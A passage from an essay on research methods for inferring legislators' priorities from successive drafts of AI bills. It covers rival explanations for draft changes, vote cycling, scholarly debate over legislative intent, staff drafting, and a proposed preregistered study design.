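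The clearest evidence of lawmakers' priorities is a choice between two goals when they can't have both. Suppose a member proposes to fund an AI testing laboratory by cutting research grants, and the committee votes on that amendment alone. The vote shows how each member ranks the laboratory against those grants, regardless of how much of the bill's text is about either one.

### Bills as signals to voters

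Introduced bills rarely force sponsors to choose between priorities. Only four of the 365 AI bills in the 118th Congress passed, so most sponsors had little reason to expect that anyone would have to pay for their proposals. A sponsor could promise strict audits to one group of voters and grants for startups to another without settling how to fund either. Sponsors get credit when they introduce a bill, through a press release or a mention by an advocacy group, while the hard bargaining comes later or not at all.

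Politicians also tend to talk about issues their voters already care about, as German parties did in more than 40,000 press releases between 2000 and 2010. If bills work the same way, a surge of deepfake bills is good evidence that legislators think voters worry about deepfakes, but weaker evidence that legislators would give up anything to stop deepfakes.

A sponsor's behavior after introducing a bill helps to show whether the bill is a serious attempt to pass a law or only a signal. A sponsor who wants a law usually looks for cosponsors in the other party, presses for a hearing and accepts unwelcome amendments, while one who mainly wants to take a position may announce the bill, leave it in committee and file the same text again next session. This test is unfair to members of the minority party, who may be unable to get a hearing even if they want one.

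### Other reasons a draft might change

When a new draft drops a requirement, a change of mind is only one possible explanation. How far a piece of evidence favors it depends on how likely that evidence would be under each explanation:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{shift}\mid e)}{\Pr(\text{rival}\mid e)}=\frac{\Pr(e\mid \text{shift})}{\Pr(e\mid \text{rival})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{shift})}{\Pr(\text{rival})}$$

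where $e$ is the evidence, "shift" is a real change in priorities, and "rival" is some other explanation. Suppose a sponsor drops audits from an AI bill. She might do this 80 percent of the time if she had stopped caring about audits, and 70 percent of the time if she needed a colleague's vote. The ratio is about 1.1, so the deletion alone hardly helps. Now suppose that she also leaves audits out of her next bill, when she no longer needs that vote. If the chance of this is 60 percent after a change of mind and 10 percent after a bargain, the ratio is 6. A researcher should look for evidence of the second kind, and where to look depends on the rival.

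The wording of successive bills can change because the author or the majority has changed, even if no legislator has changed position. Senators Abraham Ribicoff and Gaylord Nelson pressed for car safety legislation in the 1960s, but by 1966 Warren Magnuson, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had displaced them. Wilkerson and colleagues retell the story to show how much a bill-by-bill history can miss. Comparing an early Ribicoff bill with Magnuson's would show how the two senators differed, but not necessarily that either had changed his mind. Comparing successive drafts by the same author, such as Senator Wiener's two AI safety bills, avoids this problem. Elections cause a similar one. Suppose 55 of a chamber's 100 members support audits, and voters replace 15 of them with opponents. The majority now opposes audits, although none of the 85 returning members has changed position.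 Comparing the returning members' votes on similar amendments would show that their positions had stayed the same.

A sponsor may drop audits from a bill in exchange for votes and still want them as much as before. Such a bargain shows that she prefers a bill without audits to no bill, but she may have felt that way from the start. If there was a bargain, the same draft will probably contain something for the other side, or a former opponent will become a supporter. Amendments with named sponsors and recorded votes are much better evidence than the vote on final passage, because vote trading can produce unanimous votes that hide disagreement. Committee reports may not help, since several staff members told Gluck and Bressman that it can be virtually impossible to find the political deal in a bill's official history.

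If a committee adds security testing to an AI bill a month after a major cyberattack, its members may have already cared about security but not known how large the danger was. Dated impact assessments can help test this. If a new assessment doubles the expected damage and the committee's demands rise accordingly, new information is enough to explain the amendment. A change in priorities would also appear where the facts had stayed the same, for example if the committee began to accept higher costs to prevent harms unrelated to the attack. Lobbying records are useful mainly for their dates. For example, OpenAI's 2022 paper can't have prompted any change that EU negotiators made before they received it.

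A rushed draft may lose detail on a subject that lawmakers care about. For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (2002), Nourse and Schacter interviewed 18 lawyers who worked on Senate Judiciary Committee bills. They found that drafting ranged from careful work by several staff members to last-minute writing on the Senate floor, and that pressures of time and compromise made ambiguity inevitable. Cuts made for lack of time would probably affect many subjects at once, and the same lawmakers might restore the detail in a later bill. Vague wording is particularly weak evidence of indifference. In Gluck and Bressman's survey, 99 percent of respondents said the need for consensus causes ambiguity, and 77 percent said not knowing the best answer does.

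Congress's legislative counsel may rewrite much of a lobbyist's or staff member's text in standard language. In 2007, Roll Call's *More Bills, More Lawyers for Leg. Offices* reported that these lawyers, 39 in the House office and 30 in the Senate office, drafted about 98 percent of the legislation Congress handled. As with AI-assisted writing, a researcher can look for the same phrases in unrelated bills, then check whether the rewording changed any coded duty. The lawyers' instructions would be the most direct evidence, but the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel promises to keep its communications with members and staff confidential.

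A provision on AI may become law as part of another bill. Wilkerson and colleagues found that 62 percent of the bills that became law in the 111th Congress were longer at enactment than at introduction. Leaving out minor laws and appropriations, the average law grew to between two and four times its original length, depending on whether they counted a few giant bills. When a bill doubles in length, at least half of the final text is new, and much of it may come from other members' bills. The researcher should therefore follow the AI provision from bill to bill and ignore its share of each bill's text. Text-reuse software is better for tracing provisions than the Congressional Research Service's list of related bills. In 2014, the list for the Affordable Care Act included two bills about mortgage credits for service members, because the Senate had replaced the text of a bill on that subject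 with the Affordable Care Act.

Support for a provision can also shift from one party to another between bills. The requirement to buy health insurance first appeared in Congress in Republican bills in 1993, as an alternative to President Clinton's plan, but it became law in 2010 over united Republican opposition. A reader could not tell from the wording alone which coalition it served.

### Whether a legislature can intend anything

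All of these tests concern particular people or groups, but claims about what a legislature intended face a deeper objection. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it", so legislative intent is a contradiction in terms. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler, 2017) separates two parts of this argument.

One part is about majority voting. Suppose three equal blocs of legislators rank three versions of an AI bill:

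| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mandatory audits | Public disclosure | A study |
| B | Public disclosure | A study | Mandatory audits |
| C | A study | Mandatory audits | Public disclosure |

Bloc C would rather wait, but if the legislature must act now, C prefers audits because it considers disclosure useless paperwork. Blocs A and C prefer audits to disclosure, A and B prefer disclosure to a study, and B and C prefer a study to audits. Every version loses to another by two to one, so no version can be called the majority's choice.

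The result then depends on the order of the votes. If legislators first choose between audits and disclosure, audits win and then lose to a study. If they first choose between disclosure and a study, disclosure wins and then loses to audits. A new committee chair could turn a bill for a study into a bill for mandatory audits just by changing the order, even if nobody's preferences changed. Someone comparing the two drafts would see an apparently large change in priorities.

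Shepsle also argues that legislators can vote the same way for different reasons. One might support a disclosure rule because it will expose careless AI companies, and another because it will reduce the pressure on Congress to require audits. Together, their reasons don't form a single purpose.

Doerfler reviews several replies. The legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey argued that real legislatures are much more stable than the voting theory predicts. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that people routinely attribute intentions to companies, armies and other groups. The linguist Timothy Grinsell noted that one person can get into a similar cycle when using several criteria to judge, for example, which of three people is healthiest, yet nobody concludes from this that individuals have no intentions.

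Doerfler thinks both sides are wrong to focus on adding up individual attitudes. Two people who happen to walk side by side through a park don't share an intention, while two people on a date do, because each intends that they walk together and tries to keep pace. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its employees have never heard of, because they have accepted that its general counsel decides such things. Members of Congress have no such arrangement letting a bill's sponsors speak for them. On this view, Congress intends to enact the text and little else. "Legislative intent" is a useful fiction in which readers imagine a single author and ask what that author would have meant.

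Other scholars still argue that collective intent is real. Richard Ekins argues that a legislature has intentions because its members coordinate in particular ways. *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, in The New Rambler Review, finds his account persuasive. According to Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, Ekins locates the intent in the proposal before the legislature and treats members' private aims as irrelevant. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, argue that a legislature's procedures and structures give it a point of view, which may differ from any intention its members share. Victoria Nourse's *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* dismisses the standard objection as "cheap intent skepticism" and recommends looking for the meaning of a legislature's decisions instead of imagining its mind.

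These defenses support draft comparison less than they seem to. If Ekins is right, the intent belongs to the text that the legislature adopted, and an earlier draft matters mainly as an alternative it passed over. Nourse gives drafts a larger role, but in *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2012) she argues that later textual decisions trump earlier ones and that readers should work backward from the last one. It would then be most useful to compare the final text with the version just before it, and a score for all the changes since the bill was introduced would mean much less. None of these accounts implies that a growing share of words about safety reveals a growing intent to protect people.

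### Who writes the words

Gluck and Bressman's survey is the best evidence on how a bill's text relates to the people who vote on it. In 2011 and 2012, they asked staff from both parties and both chambers the same 171 questions, covering 26 committees and the two drafting offices. Respondents confirmed that members of Congress don't draft the text themselves, and most said members deal with policy at a more abstract level and leave the text to staff. In their second article, Bressman and Gluck add that nonpartisan lawyers often have the main role in writing the text, while other staff help members make policy.

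Members still limit what their staff write. Several respondents said they would lose their jobs if they worked against their members' wishes. So some features of a text are better evidence about politicians than others. The choice between "robust" and "reliable" probably came from a staff member, but a member is more likely to have known about a $500 million revenue threshold or an exemption for open models, because those are policy decisions. This is another reason to prefer coded duties to word counts in a study of priorities.

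The documents that explain a bill also have many authors. Cross and Gluck, in *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (2020), report that the Congressional Research Service sometimes writes the explanatory statement in a conference report, and that committee reports regularly copy passages from its studies. A language model that extracts "Congress's purpose" from such a report may be summarizing what a research analyst wrote. It would also recover only the official reasons, as in the Romanian test.

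The survey's 137 respondents were volunteers from a pool of about 650 lawyers, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey covered only Congress and took place long before staff could draft with AI.

Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, argues that no survey of this kind could settle what Congress intended. Even if legislators rely on a committee report to understand a bill, they vote for the text. Whether the report or the text counts as Congress's decision depends on how courts and legislatures ought to share power, which researchers can't discover by interviewing staff. This seems right, and it applies equally to software. Even a program that perfectly predicted which clauses legislators had in mind wouldn't settle whose thoughts should count. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by limiting their claims to a named sponsor, a party or the majority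 on a particular amendment.

### A stronger design

The most convincing study available would follow one actor over time, which rules out a change of author, and would state in advance what a real shift should look like. It could go as follows:

1. Choose a legislator or institution with several bills on the same subject. Collect every draft, along with the amendments that this actor proposed, accepted or opposed, including those that failed.
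2. Write the codebook and the prediction, choose any language model and prompt, and publish all of this before coding the drafts.
3. Have two people code a random sample of the changed clauses without knowing which version came first or who wanted the change. Use their labels to correct the model's totals.
4. Compare the results with the prediction for a real shift and with what each rival explanation would predict.

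For example, a researcher may want to know whether a state senator has come to care less about regulating AI companies, or has only been trading strictness for votes. A sponsor who is trading should stop loosening her bills once she has enough votes. A sponsor who has changed her mind should keep going. The results might look like one of these invented patterns:

| Pattern | Looser changes while she needed votes | Looser changes once she had them |
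|---|---|---|
| Fits a bargain | 24 of 40 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Fits a change of mind | 24 of 40 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Both patterns begin with the same 24 loosened duties, so studying that stage alone couldn't distinguish them. In the first pattern, the rates differ by 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22. The true margin would be wider because one amendment can loosen several duties, and the formula treats each as a separate decision.

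The researcher would also have to define "enough votes" in advance. A sponsor who loosens a bill after securing a majority may be trying to avoid a veto like the one that stopped SB 1047, and this would wrongly appear in the table as a change of mind. Public statements and the dates of meetings with the governor's office could help tell the two apart.

Few politicians have written enough AI bills for this design. The most promising subjects are state legislators who reintroduce a proposal session after session. A sponsor who revises the same proposal four or five times leaves a record of which provisions she kept even when keeping them was hard. A bill refiled without changes wouldn't help much, because refiling takes almost no effort.
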